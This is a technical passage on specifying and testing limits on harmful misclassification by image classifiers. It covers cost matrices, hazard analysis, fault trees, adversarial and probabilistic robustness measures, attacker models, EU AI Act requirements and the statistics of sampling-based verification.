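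The crowd ratings, the individual image labels and WordNet each produced a different matrix. Trucks and cars, for instance, were closer in the crowd ratings and in WordNet than in the image labels. The choice of matrix also affected accuracy. An ordinary network reached 91.85%, while networks trained with the matrices reached 91.17% (crowd ratings), 86.03% (WordNet) and 83.61% (image labels).

However, the workers rated how surprising a mistake would be, not how much harm it would do. Most people would find it reasonable to mistake a pedestrian for a cyclist, but the example above assigns that mistake a cost of 200. A crowd could rate harm instead if the question described the decision and its consequences, but specialised systems would still need experts.

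Hazard analysis starts from the harm and works back to the label. The usual method is the hazard and operability study, or HAZOP, which comes from the chemical industry. Qi, Conmy and colleagues (2022), in *A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems*, describe four steps: the organisers form a team of specialists, who divide the system into parts, look for ways each part could deviate from its design, and record the hazards, causes and remedies. To find deviations, the team combines guide words such as "no", "less" and "late" with properties of each part. For instance, by combining "no" with "action", Qi and colleagues found that an underwater vehicle could drift off course if its camera sent no data. They extend the method to the network's development, where the team also looks for threats such as poisoned training data.

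HAZOP is slow and depends on what the team knows. It would be impractical for every pair of labels in ImageNet, since 1,000 labels allow 999,000 confusions. Grouping labels by the decision they lead to reduces the work. If the system has five decisions, the team needs at most 4,000 harm ratings, and many of those will be identical.

Some operators have already written the system's safety requirements as formal rules. *Incorporating System-level Safety Requirements in Perception Models via Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Lane and colleagues, 2024) turns such rules into safety scores and uses them as a reward when fine-tuning a network. In simulation, systems with these networks were safer than systems with ordinary ones. The scores cover only hazards that someone has written a rule for, so the operator still needs the hazard analysis.

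### Similar labels can be dangerous to confuse

Similarity helps predict which mistakes a network will make. *Semantic Depth Matters* (2025) traces many of the mistakes of vision networks to classes that the networks treat as similar. Other classes are confused for different reasons. A coral reef and a rock beauty are not similar, but they are linked because rock beauties are fish that live on reefs. Even a perfect account of which mistakes are likely would not show how harmful they are.

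Path similarity is also symmetric, because the number of links between two words is the same in both directions, but harm often depends on the direction of the mistake. The driving example assigns 1,000 to mistaking a pedestrian for a plastic bag and 10 to the reverse, and no symmetric score can express both. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2021; not the team that tested CLIP) classes mistaking a red light for a green one as a safety-critical error and every other confusion of the lights as a matter of performance. A word hierarchy would presumably put "red light" and "green light" side by side, so path similarity would treat this error as minor.

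A similarity score also ignores where the label appears. In the 2018 paper's cheque example, a similarity bound of δ = 0.8 allows the network to read a 1 as a 2 but not as a 9. Yet the permitted mistake changes the amount by $100 if it occurs in the hundreds place, while the forbidden one changes it by $8 if it occurs in the units place.

A digit that is wrong by d steps in a place worth p dollars changes the amount by d × p, and the similarity bound limits only d. On a plain chain of digits, δ = 0.8 allows every digit of a four-digit amount to be wrong by one, for a total error of up to $1,111. At δ = 0.3, each digit can be wrong by five, for a total error of up to $5,555. Errors in different places can also cancel out. Reading $199 as $200 gets two digits wrong by nine steps each but changes the amount by only $1.

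A bound on digit similarity therefore does not bound the money lost. A bank that wants to lose no more than $50 on a cheque should compare the whole amount written with the whole amount read. It might also weight overpayments and underpayments differently, since it can correct an underpayment when the customer complains, while someone who was paid too much may keep quiet.

### From a system safety target to a limit on the network

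A cost matrix identifies the severe errors but doesn't give an acceptable rate for them. Dong and colleagues derive that rate from a safety target for the whole system. They first list the safety properties that stakeholders want and use HAZOP to find ways the system could lose them. If a remedy introduces a new safety property, the team repeats the analysis.

The team then links each cause to its consequences in a chain of events and combines the chains in a fault tree. The tree has basic events at the bottom, such as a misclassification or a broken propeller, and a violated safety property at the top. Logic gates connect the levels. The event above an OR gate happens if any of the failures below it happens, while the event above an AND gate requires all of them. If the failures are independent, their probabilities multiply at an AND gate and, when they are small, roughly add at an OR gate.

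Analysts can also work down the tree, fixing a tolerable probability for the top event and trying different probabilities for the basic events until a practical combination meets it. The probability they choose for misclassification becomes the network's requirement. Dong and colleagues state it as a limit on pmi, the probability of misclassification per random input, counting only misclassifications that affect safety. If the network exceeds the limit, its developers retrain it and assess it again.

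Backup systems can greatly loosen this requirement. Suppose a vehicle is allowed to hit a pipe on at most one mission in 10,000, and that a collision requires both a misclassified pipe and a sonar failure (again with invented numbers). If the sonar fails on one mission in 100, the network can misclassify a pipe on one mission in 100 and still meet the target. But this calculation assumes that the failures are independent. *Causal Bayesian Networks for Data-driven Safety Analysis of Complex Systems* (2025) criticises that assumption because failures can share a cause. For example, a cloud of bubbles might disturb both the camera and the sonar. If the sonar fails on one in ten of the missions on which the network misclassifies a pipe, the vehicle will hit pipes ten times as often as the target allows.

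The target for the top event has to come from outside the tree. Dong and colleagues find no settled standard for systems with learned components, so they look at principles from other fields. French railway law requires a new system to be at least as safe as comparable existing ones, and American regulators require new medical devices to be substantially equivalent to a device already on the market. British law requires operators to reduce risk as far as is reasonably practicable. For many learning systems, Dong and colleagues favour comparing the system with people. Proposals for self-driving cars, for example, range from being as safe as human drivers, in measures such as deaths per mile, to being a hundred times safer.

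The main case study is an underwater vehicle that inspects equipment in a simulated tank. Its network has to recognise six objects: a pipe, a gas tank, a gas canister, an oil barrel, a floating ball and a docking cage. In the hazard study, the team applied the guide word "wrong value" to the data passing from the network to the route planner. They recorded misclassification as the cause, with consequences that included erratic navigation, collisions and failed inspections. As remedies, they proposed acoustic guidance, a minimum reliability for recognising critical objects, and keeping the maximum safe distance when the vehicle is uncertain. In the fault tree, a misclassification leads through three intermediate events to the loss of a safe distance.

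The team proposed setting the required probability by comparing the vehicle with human divers or with the operators of remotely controlled vehicles, but data on how well people do the job are scarce, so they left it as a symbol, P_req. Qi and colleagues, who studied a vehicle from the same project, likewise write the required reliability as "greater than X".

In the case study, Dong and colleagues do report the network's test score for each object. The score is average precision, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines how many of the objects the network finds with how many of its detections are correct.

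| Object | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Pipe | 0.971 | 0.914 |
| Floating ball | 0.909 | 0.883 |
| Gas canister | 0.874 | 0.843 |
| Gas tank | 0.993 | 0.938 |
| Oil barrel | 0.843 | 0.830 |
| Docking cage | 0.911 | 0.715 |
| Mean | 0.917 | 0.854 |

Without a target, an operator can't judge whether a score of 0.843 is good enough for an oil barrel. The operator should also look at the harmful confusions separately, because adversarial training lowers the mean score by only about 0.06 but lowers the score for the docking cage by almost 0.20. That could be the most important loss if the vehicle has to dock by itself.

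*Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) derives an allowable rate of missed signs for a system that warns pilots when a taxiing aircraft approaches a "No Entry" sign. The analysis rates a faulty warning system as a minor hazard, because the pilots should be watching for the signs anyway, and aviation guidance allows minor failures at an average rate of 10⁻³ per flight hour. Pai uses an earlier fault tree that allocates 4 × 10⁻⁴ per flight to missed signs. Assuming an average flight of four hours with two signs, this becomes 2 × 10⁻⁴ per taxi operation, or two missed signs in 10,000.

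The camera takes 12 images as the aircraft approaches, and the system confirms a sign if the network detects it in at least six of them. The system therefore fails if the network misses the sign in seven or more. If p is the probability of a miss in one image, and misses are independent, the probability of failure is

P(failure) = Σᵢ₌₇¹² C(12, i) · pⁱ · (1 − p)¹²⁻ⁱ

where C(12, i) is the number of ways to choose i images out of 12. The limit of 2 × 10⁻⁴ corresponds to p ≈ 0.124. Pai sets the requirement at 0.1, for which the formula gives a failure probability of about 5 × 10⁻⁵. A network that misses the sign in one image in ten can therefore be part of a system that misses two signs in 10,000.

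Much of that improvement depends on independence, an assumption that Pai states and defends. But consecutive images of the same sign look much alike, and glare that hides the sign in one may hide it in the next. In the extreme case where the network either detects the sign in all 12 images or misses it in all 12, the system fails one time in ten, which is 500 times the limit. An attacker could come close to this case by putting a sticker on the sign, because the sticker would appear in every image. Pai's analysis covers ordinary operation and assumes that no one adversarially changes the images during processing, so its limit of 0.1 would not be a safe requirement for a system under attack.

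### Signs that the cost matrix is wrong

Some harm scores in the matrix will turn out to be wrong once the system is in use. To find them, the operator should log the true object, the label, the decision and the resulting harm for each known confusion, then compare the average harm with the score. For example, if cars that slow down for plastic bags are often hit from behind, a score of 2 for that mistake is too low.

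Harm scores that are too low are easier to spot from logs than scores that are too high, because serious harm is often rare. If 300 mistakes of one kind have caused no accidents, the true accident rate could still be about 1% (the upper end of a 95% confidence range). If an accident has a harm score of 1,000, that rate would give an average score of 10 per mistake. Logs also omit mistakes that nobody noticed and those that no attacker has caused yet.

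Disagreement between raters can reveal a badly chosen penalty before any accident happens. If half the raters score a confusion 0 and the other half score it 4, the average is 2, the same as if everyone had chosen 2. The operator should therefore keep the individual scores and ask the raters what they had in mind, since they may have been imagining different decisions. Mistaking a person for a pallet will seem harmless to a rater who thinks a warehouse robot will stop for any large object, but very harmful to one who thinks it will try to lift the pallet.

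The grouping of labels can also be wrong if it leaves out later decisions. The driving example groups "pedestrian" with "fallen branch" because the car stops for both. But if the car then waits for pedestrians and steers around branches, it would start moving while a pedestrian mislabelled "fallen branch" is still in the road.

Engineers can look for such cases by replaying recorded journeys in a simulator. They swap one label for its supposed equivalent, let the decision module continue, and check whether any later command changes. If one does, they should split the group and assign a penalty to confusing the two labels. They need to repeat the test whenever the decision module changes, because a new rule for driving around obstacles can make a previously harmless confusion dangerous even if the network hasn't changed.

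## Writing the bound as a claim that can be tested

Hazard analysis gives an operator a list of severe errors and a tolerable rate for them. An engineer cannot test a bound such as "severe errors on at most 0.1% of inputs" until it also specifies where the inputs come from, whether anyone has altered them, and how much evidence would be enough.

### The six parts of a claim

The table shows a complete claim, with invented numbers, for a bank whose app reads photographed cheques. The attacker steals cheques from the post, photographs them and alters the image files.

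| Part | The bank's wording |
|---|---|
| Inputs covered | Photographs of cheques, drawn at random from a month of ordinary deposits |
| What the attacker may do | Use the network's weights and change each pixel value by up to 4/255, but not choose the cheque |
| Errors that count | The network reads an amount more than $50 above the written one |
| Maximum probability | 0.1% of cheques |
| Number of attempts | Five cheques before the bank reviews the account |
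| Statistical confidence | 95% |

Without the first part, the bank could test whatever cheques are easiest to collect. Suppose that, when there is no attack, the network makes this error on 0.02% of neatly written cheques and 1% of hurried ones. In a test set with 5% hurried cheques, the error rate is about 0.07%, which is within the limit. If 40% of real deposits are hurried, the rate in use is about 0.41%. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation and Operational Profiles*, point out that ordinary accuracy testing relies on the test set representing real use. Developers often collect balanced data instead, so that the network learns every class well.

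If the claim omits the attacker, readers have to guess whether 0.1% applies to ordinary deposits or altered ones. The ordinary CIFAR-10 network misclassified about 5% of unaltered images and about 100% of altered ones. Adding "robust to adversarial attack" doesn't help, because almost any network withstands a small enough change.

Unless a claim defines which errors count, misreading $100 as $101 counts the same as misreading it as $900. No test result could contradict a claim without a maximum, such as "severe errors are rare".

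The number of attempts matters because the 0.1% bound applies to each cheque. Over five cheques, the thief's chance of at least one success is at most 0.5%, but over a thousand independent attempts it could reach about 63%.

Confidence describes how much the result might depend on which cheques were in the sample. If testers attack 100 photographs without causing a severe error, the true rate for that attack could still be about 3%, which is thirty times the limit. A larger sample gives a more precise estimate of how often that attack works, but it doesn't show how often a stronger attack would work.

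### Four ways to measure error

The maximum in a claim can refer to several different quantities. They differ mainly in what they average over.

Zhao and colleagues define pmi, the probability of misclassification per random input, as

pmi = ∫ 1[f(x) ≠ y(x)] · Op(x) dx

Here f(x) is the network's label for input x, y(x) is the true label, and Op(x) is the operational profile, written as a probability density. The bracket 1[…] equals 1 if the statement inside is true and 0 otherwise. If there are finitely many possible inputs, pmi is the total probability of the inputs the network gets wrong. An operator who cares only about severe errors can replace the condition in the bracket with "f(x) is a severe error for y(x)".

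This measure averages over inputs but not separately over perturbations, because the profile already includes any blur or dirt that occurs in ordinary use. Zhao and colleagues also assume that successive inputs are independent, which is doubtful for a camera that photographs the same sign twelve times.

Worst-case error averages over inputs too, but takes the most harmful perturbation of each one:

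worst-case error = E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ max over ‖d‖ ≤ ε of 1[f(x + d) ≠ y] ]

E stands for the average over inputs x and their true labels y, d is the change to the input, and ‖d‖ is its size in the stated distance. Despite its name, the measure doesn't guarantee anything about a particular input, because it is an expectation over the data, as Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) stress in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*. A network with a worst-case error of 10% may have no defence on one photograph in ten.

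Probabilistic robustness replaces the most harmful perturbation with a random one. For a single input x with true label y, it is

PR(x) = P[f(x + d) = y], with d drawn from a stated distribution

For example, d might change each pixel value by a random amount between −ε and ε. PR(x) averages over perturbations of one fixed input, so testers average it again over many inputs to get a figure for the whole network.

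The idea comes from Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, who work with the opposite probability, that of a violation. They define

s(x) = max over i ≠ c of (zᵢ(x) − z_c(x))

where zᵢ is the network's raw score for label i and c is a reference label. When s is zero or more, some other label scores at least as high as c, so the violation probability is P[s(X) ≥ 0] for a randomly perturbed input X.

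Webb and colleagues take c to be the network's own label for the unaltered input, which may be wrong. Zhao and colleagues illustrate the problem with a classifier that labels everything "dog". Its label never changes, so it is perfectly robust in this sense, but it is useless. *Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir, 2026) uses the true label, as does the formula for PR(x).

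Expected cost weights each mistake by its harm:

expected cost = E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ C(y, f(x)) ]

C is the cost matrix, with zeros for correct labels. In this form, the measure averages over inputs with no added perturbation. For a claim about attacks, the operator can replace C(y, f(x)) with the highest cost that any perturbation within the budget can cause.

All four measures involve some averaging, but a claim can also avoid it. In an example that Webb and colleagues take from earlier work on verification, a network chooses one of five steering decisions to keep an unmanned aircraft from hitting another aircraft, using data such as their positions and speeds. Engineers check whether any input in a stated range violates a safety property, and a single violation fails the network.

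### Random noise and deliberate attacks

For most applications, Webb and colleagues also prefer a tolerable failure rate to a demand for zero failures. Engineers then only need to show that the probability of a violation is below a threshold, which can take much less computation for a large network than proving that no failure exists.

That approach works well when the disturbance is random, as with sensor noise, but it is weaker for attacks. As a simplified example, suppose the choice between two labels depends on a weighted sum of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image, with weights of equal size. If changing one value within the budget can shift the sum by at most one unit, an attacker who changes every value in the harmful direction can shift it by 3,072 units. With uniform random noise, most of the changes cancel out, and the standard deviation of the shift is only 32 units.

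If an image's label changes after a shift of 307 units, a tenth of what the attacker can achieve, the attacker succeeds on the first try. Random noise would succeed less than once in 10²⁰ tries, because a shift that large is 9.6 standard deviations from the average. Real networks are not simple weighted sums, but this kind of cancellation is a large part of why they tolerate noise much better than attacks.

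Zhang and colleagues describe probabilistic robustness as the probability that an attack fails, but this is accurate only for an attacker who picks perturbations at random from the chosen distribution. To improve the average over perturbations, their training method gives less weight to the most extreme adversarial examples. An operator who expects deliberate attacks would need to check that this hasn't raised the worst-case error.

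### Applying the measures to one network

Suppose engineers test a network on 10,000 images drawn from its operational profile. They use the same perturbation budget for the noise, the attacks and the proofs. An image counts as certified if the network labels it correctly and a proof shows that no change within the budget can alter the label.

| Test | Result | Images |
|---|---|---|
| Errors on unaltered images | 2% | 200 |
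| Severe errors on unaltered images | 0.2% | 20 |
| Errors under random noise | 3% | 300 on average |
| Errors under the best attack found | 45% | 4,500 |
| Images not certified | 60% | 6,000 |

The estimate of pmi is 2%, or 0.2% if only severe errors count. To estimate the expected cost, suppose a severe error costs 100 units and any other error costs 1. The 20 severe errors add up to 2,000 units, over 90% of the total, and the other 180 errors add up to 180, so the average is 0.218 units per image.

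Average probabilistic robustness is 97%. If the 200 images misclassified without noise keep the same wrong labels under noise, Webb and colleagues' definition gives 99%, because it doesn't count those images as violations. The average also doesn't show how the failures are distributed. The remaining 100 errors might come from 100 images that always fail under noise, or from all 9,800 correctly labelled images failing about 1% of the time. In the second case, someone who kept adding fresh noise could eventually get any image mislabelled.

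Worst-case error on these images is between 45% and 60%. The attack produced mislabelled versions of 4,500 images, so the error is at least 45%. The proofs rule out a mistake on another 4,000, so it is at most 60%. The remaining 1,500 are undecided. Some may have a harmful perturbation that the attack missed, and others may be safe even though the proof method was too imprecise to show it. Computing the exact figure is NP-hard in general, so no known method can do it in reasonable time for every large network.

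If the operator's limit is 40%, the attack has shown that the network fails to meet it on these images. The network does meet a limit of 60%. If the limit is 50%, the engineers don't know whether the network meets it, and they need either a stronger attack or a better proof. To extend any of these conclusions from the 10,000 images to the whole operational profile, they must also allow for sampling error.

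The attack figure is not conclusive, although developers have often treated it as if it were. Gilmer and colleagues count 18 published defences that later researchers found less robust than first reported. One warning sign of a faulty evaluation is what they call hardness inversion, in which a network appears to do better against a more powerful attacker. If a network seems to withstand white-box attacks better than black-box ones, for instance, the white-box attack is probably faulty, because an attacker with the weights can always ignore them and use the black-box method.

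The five results give very little information about severe errors under attack. If the attack accepted any wrong label, its 4,500 successes could include no severe errors beyond the 20 that occur without an attack. But an attacker who aimed for severe errors might be able to cause one on every uncertified image. With the same costs as before, the worst-case expected cost could be anywhere from about 0.65 to 60 units per image.

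### The freedom of real attackers

A perturbation budget describes an attacker who receives a random input and may alter it slightly. Gilmer and colleagues found that well over fifty papers on defences used this description, and they looked for real systems it might fit. They sorted attackers by the inputs each attacker is free to submit.

| What the attacker may submit | Example |
|---|---|
| A given input with changes no person could detect | No convincing case found |
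| A given input with any changes that preserve its content | Streaming a pay-per-view boxing match past a copyright filter |
| Any input that looks genuine to a person | Entering a building in disguise, past guards and face-recognition cameras |
| Any input that contains the required content | Sending spam or malware |
| Any input at all | Unlocking a stolen phone that uses face recognition |

Viewers of the pirated boxing match don't mind an obvious border or odd cropping, so the pirate has no reason to keep the changes small. The spammer doesn't start from someone else's image. Even when an attack has to be subtle, a limit on pixel changes is a poor guide to what people notice. Shifting a photograph sideways by one pixel is barely visible, but for most images it is a large change by the usual distance measures.

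Attackers may also prefer methods that don't involve the network's weaknesses. Researchers often motivate their work with subtly altered stop signs, but Gilmer and colleagues point out that knocking the sign over is easier, needs no technical knowledge and always works. They are also sceptical that attackers would use cheques altered to fool a network. If the photograph doesn't match what a teller later sees, the bank will only reverse the payment sooner, so ordinary forgery may be more attractive.

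A network trained on MNIST digits had resisted many attempts to break it within its L∞ budget. Its accuracy fell to 0% when attackers ignored that budget and changed the background pixels freely, leaving the digit readable. Drawing a line at a random angle across the image also worked well without any access to the network's weights, and the median number of tries before an error was six.

The claim's description of the attacker should therefore state who chooses the starting input, what the alteration must preserve, and any budget. In the bank example, the thief has to use whatever cheques are in the post. A dishonest customer can write dozens of cheques and deposit only one that a copy of the network misreads, so the bank's limit of 0.1% doesn't cover that customer.

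The order in which attackers and the defender commit also matters. If attackers have to commit to a method first, the defender can collect examples of it and train the network on them. Most researchers assume the harder case for the defender, in which the defender commits first and attackers then study the finished network.

### Submitting an unaltered mistake

Gilmer and colleagues describe an even simpler method, the test set attack, in which the attacker submits ordinary inputs unchanged and hopes for a mistake. Against the invented network, this works about once in fifty tries. An attacker who has the test images and a copy of the network can find one of the 20 images that cause a severe error and submit it.

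Adversarial training often makes this attack easier, because it tends to increase ordinary error. A random unaltered image is over twelve times as likely to fool the most robust CIFAR-10 network as it is to fool the best ordinary one. Gilmer and colleagues conclude that we should assume a defence that increases ordinary error makes the system less secure, unless there is evidence to the contrary. But some of the same researchers had earlier shown, on an artificial data set, that a powerful attacker could reliably find errors even when the network's error rate was below 10⁻⁸.

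Ian Goodfellow, a co-author of the paper, disagrees with part of this argument in a separate passage. He thinks that how easily attackers can find and repeat an error matters more for security than how much of the input space produces errors. His example is the fast gradient sign method, which takes a single step that moves every pixel by the full budget in the direction that increases the network's error. The method produces only one altered image per original, a tiny fraction of all possible images, but that image fools most undefended networks.

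Goodfellow recommends choosing between networks according to how often attacks are likely to occur. If q is the share of inputs that come from an attacker, then

overall error = (1 − q) · ordinary error + q · error under attack

In one comparison that the paper reproduces, a defended network was preferable to an undefended one only if attacks made up at least 7.1% of inputs. The same formula can compare the invented network with an ordinary one that misclassifies 0.5% of unaltered images and every attacked image. Assuming the invented network's error under attack is 45%, it is better if q is above about 2.7%. If its true error under attack is 60%, q has to be above about 3.6%.

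The formula is useful for choosing a network, but it assumes that attackers use the tested method on inputs they did not choose. It also treats all errors as equally harmful. If one successful attack would empty a bank account, the operator would need to weight errors by the harm they cause and may want the more robust network even when attacks are very rare.

### Requirements in law and standards

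*Article 15* of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk systems to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. Robustness here means coping with errors, faults and inconsistencies, for example by having a backup. The paragraph on cybersecurity specifically requires measures against adversarial examples "where appropriate".

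Article 15 doesn't set an error rate, a perturbation budget or a confidence level. Under the article, what is appropriate depends on the system and its risks, and the Commission must encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods.

The article does not apply yet either. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the requirements for high-risk systems, partly because the supporting standards were late. The requirements will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as remote biometric identification, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by the safety laws in Annex I. Systems on the market before the relevant date must comply only if their design later changes significantly, but providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.

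Article 15 doesn't apply directly to products in one part of Annex I. The 2026 regulation moved machinery there, and the Commission must write corresponding requirements into machinery law by 2 August 2028. The Commission must also take the Act's requirements into account when it makes civil aviation rules. Those rules would presumably cover a warning system for taxiing aircraft like the one Pai analysed.

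The international standard ISO/IEC 24029-2 deals with proving robustness. According to Genorma's catalogue entry, *Artificial intelligence (AI)*, it covers how to select, apply and manage formal methods for neural networks. That scope does not include a pass mark.

European standards bodies are writing more specific documents to support the Act. Once the EU formally recognises such a standard as harmonised, a company that follows it is legally presumed to meet the corresponding requirements. prEN 18282, a draft on cybersecurity for AI systems, is the closest to Article 15's wording on attacks. CEN and CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) presents the draft, which they sent to their members for comment in May 2026. Its scope, as given in DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, a project record from the German standards institute, includes adversarial examples. The standard is meant to provide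 "objective criteria" for deciding whether a measure adequately achieves a security goal, but the scope doesn't mention an error rate. The criteria could be numerical or a list of required procedures.

Work on accuracy and robustness is less advanced. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* titles Part 2 of a planned series "Accuracy and robustness", but the description concerns transparency. StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* lists the same part as "Transparency". The accuracy requirements now have their own Part 4, for which DIN opened a project only on 4 August 2026. It is unclear from these records which part will contain the robustness requirements. Portail Qualité, the Luxembourg government's standards portal, still lists the series as under development.

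The operator therefore has to supply the number, usually from a safety target for the whole system. Article 15 requires the provider's instructions for use to state the system's accuracy and the metrics used to measure it, but it doesn't prescribe a metric or a source of test inputs. One provider could declare 98% accuracy on a balanced test set and another 98% on a sample of real deposits. A buyer would need to see the rest of each claim to know that the two figures measure different things.

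## Checking the bound by sampling inputs

The simplest way to check a limit on severe errors is to draw inputs at random from the source named in the claim, run the network on them and count the severe errors. The error rate in a sample usually differs from the true rate, so engineers need to know by how much it could differ.

### How many tests a limit needs

If the tests are independent and each has the same probability p of a severe error, the probability of exactly k errors in n tests follows the binomial distribution:

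P(k) = C(n, k) · pᵏ · (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

Suppose the claim is that fewer than 1 input in 10,000 leads to a severe error. In a binomial test, engineers assume that the error rate is 0.0001, just high enough to make the claim false, and calculate the probability of seeing no more severe errors than they observed. If n tests produce no severe errors, that probability is 0.9999ⁿ. It first falls below 5% at n = 29,956, so that many tests without a severe error support the claim at 95% confidence. As a rule of thumb, zero severe errors in n tests supports a rate below 3/n at the same confidence level.

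The 95% means that a network at or above the limit would pass the test at most one time in twenty. A network that has passed is not necessarily 95% likely to meet the limit, because that probability also depends on how many bad networks developers submit.

If the network makes errors during testing, engineers can use the Clopper–Pearson method to calculate an upper limit on its error rate. The limit is the error rate p at which a network would make k or fewer errors exactly 5% of the time, where k is the number observed. For three errors in 30,000 tests, the observed rate is 1 in 10,000, but the upper limit is about 2.6 in 10,000, so the result does not support a claimed bound of 1 in 10,000.

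| Severe errors found | Upper limit after 30,000 tests | Tests needed to support 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 in 10,000 | 29,956 |
| 1 | 1.6 in 10,000 | about 47,400 |
| 2 | 2.1 in 10,000 | about 63,000 |
| 3 | 2.6 in 10,000 | about 77,500 |

These limits are one-sided, which suits an operator who only worries about too many errors. The two-sided version splits the 5% between both ends and, for three errors, gives a range of 0.2 to 2.9 in 10,000. A test report should state which version it uses.

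Engineers have to choose a row of the table before they start testing. If they plan for 29,956 tests, find one error and continue to 47,400, a network exactly at the limit has two chances to pass, and its probability of passing rises from 5% to about 7.6%.

The shortest test also fails many good networks. A network with half the permitted error rate has only a 22% chance of classifying all 29,956 inputs correctly. To give it about an 80% chance of passing, the engineers would need about 194,000 inputs and a rule that allows up to 12 errors.

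A limit on the overall error rate may also miss a high error rate in a rare class. If one image in 200 shows a pedestrian, a sample of 29,956 contains about 150 such images. Classifying all of them correctly supports the claim that the error rate on pedestrians is below about 2%, which is much weaker than a limit of 1 in 10,000.

Sampling alone cannot practically confirm very low limits. *DEM* (Katz, Levy and colleagues, 2024) cites aviation guidance that allows an "extremely improbable" failure at most 10⁻⁹ times per operating hour. Supporting that figure just by counting failures would take about three billion hours without one, or some 340,000 years.

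### When the count is misleading

The formula assumes independent tests, but test images often come in groups. Suppose 30,000 images are frames from 1,000 randomly chosen video clips, with 30 frames from each. The results within a clip are not independent, as with Pai's images of a single sign. The engineers can still make a valid claim by counting clips. If none of the 1,000 clips contains a severe error, the true share of clips with one is below about 0.3%, and the share of frames with one can't be higher than that. This limit is thirty times the 0.01% they would get by treating the frames as independent.

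Wrong labels matter more as the limit gets lower. If 0.1% of the labels in a set of 30,000 are wrong, that is 30 wrong labels, while a network at the limit makes only about three severe errors. Engineers usually recheck the images on which the network and the label disagree, which removes false alarms. They are less likely to recheck images on which the two agree, even though both can be wrong, particularly if the same people labelled the training data. Showing that such errors affect fewer than 1 image in 10,000 would take about 30,000 careful rechecks.

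Repeated testing can let a bad network pass. If developers build 20 versions of a network, all exactly at the limit, and test each on a fresh sample, the probability that at least one passes is 64%. They can correct for this by dividing the 5% among the 20 versions, but each version then needs about 59,900 tests without an error. If developers instead reuse one sample, and retrain the network to fix the errors they see, they will fit it to those particular images, so a later error count on the same images is poor evidence about new ones. The safest approach is to keep a test set that the developers never see and use it once.

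Even a perfect test applies only to the mix of inputs the system was receiving when the engineers drew the sample. Suppose a bank starts to accept cheques with a new layout, which make up 1 in 1,000 deposits, and the network badly misreads all of them. A severe error rate of 1 in 10,000 then rises to about 11 in 10,000. Zhao and colleagues note that an operator can track the operational profile from unlabelled inputs and use statistical methods to detect sudden changes. These methods can show that the inputs have changed, but someone still has to label some of the new ones to find out whether the network classifies them correctly.

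### Adding tests around each data point

A plain count uses each labelled input once. Zhao and colleagues also test the network on unlabelled points near the labelled ones to get more evidence from the same data. They divide the input space into small cells, estimate how often inputs will fall in each cell during operation and how often the network is wrong there, and add up the results.

Zhao and colleagues take their main example from a challenge posed by the rail company Siemens Mobility. Each input is a point in a square with sides of length 1, and the network must assign it to one of two classes. The closest two points with different labels are 0.004013 apart, measured by the larger of their horizontal and vertical distances. The researchers therefore divide the square into 250 × 250 = 62,500 cells, each 0.004 wide, and assume that all points in a cell have the same true label.

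They estimate each cell's share of use with kernel density estimation, which replaces every data point with a smooth bump and adds the bumps together. The share is the height of the resulting surface at the cell's centre multiplied by the cell's area. They repeat the calculation on random resamples of the data to estimate how uncertain that height is.

They then need a true label for each cell. A cell whose data points all have the same label gets that label. If a cell contains points with both labels, they cautiously assume the network is always wrong there. Most difficulties come from cells without data, where they let the network label random points and take the majority label as the truth.

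Finally, they draw random points in each cell and record the share that the network gets wrong. If Opᵢ is the share of use of cell i and λᵢ is its error probability, the overall estimate is

pmi = Σᵢ Opᵢ · λᵢ

If all these estimates are independent, the variance of the total is

V = Σᵢ ( E[λᵢ]² · V[Opᵢ] + E[Opᵢ]² · V[λᵢ] + V[λᵢ] · V[Opᵢ] )

where E is the estimate of a quantity and V its variance. The upper limit at 97.5% confidence is the estimated pmi plus 1.96 · √V.

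The table gives their results for this example, two artificial data sets of the same kind, and two image data sets.

| Data set | Error on test set | Average error over cells | Estimated pmi | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Siemens example | 1.80% | 0.30% | 0.49% | 0.49% |
| Artificial, sparse data | 8.00% | 0.80% | 0.83% | 0.83% |
| Artificial, dense data | 0.79% | 0.47% | 0.52% | 0.53% |
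| MNIST | 2.35% | 10.66% | 3.65% | not given |
| CIFAR-10 | 8.53% | 23.81% | 23.44% | not given |

In the Siemens example, weighting inputs by how often they occur in use raises the estimate from 0.30% to 0.49%, because the network makes most of its mistakes near the middle of the square, where inputs are also most common.

More worryingly, all three upper limits are below the error on the test set. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to the networks' robustness. But if the test set comes from the operational profile, as the model assumes for its data, the test error is a direct estimate of pmi, and an upper limit should rarely fall so far below it. The empty cells are a likely cause. If the network is wrong throughout an empty cell, the majority vote gives the wrong label as the true one, and the cell appears to have no errors. The gap fits this explanation, since the test error is almost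 ten times the upper limit with sparse data but only 1.5 times with dense data.

The printed limits may also be too narrow. They match the estimate plus 1.96 times what the paper calls the variance, but the formula requires the square root of the variance. Either the column is mislabeled and contains standard deviations, or the upper limit for the Siemens example should be about 0.88%. Even 0.88% is only half the test error, so the plain count is safer for an operator to rely on.

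### Why the cell model is hard to apply to images

The number of cells grows exponentially with the number of values in an input. Splitting each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image into two ranges would create a 925-digit number of cells. For images, Zhao and colleagues therefore trained a second network to compress each picture to a few numbers, 8 for MNIST and 16 for CIFAR-10, and divided that smaller space into cells. They tested only the most used cells, 170,000 for MNIST and 23,000 for CIFAR-10. Testing one cell at a time at the speeds they report would take about 20 hours for MNIST and 43 hours for CIFAR-10. They left out the variance, so the image results have no confidence limit.

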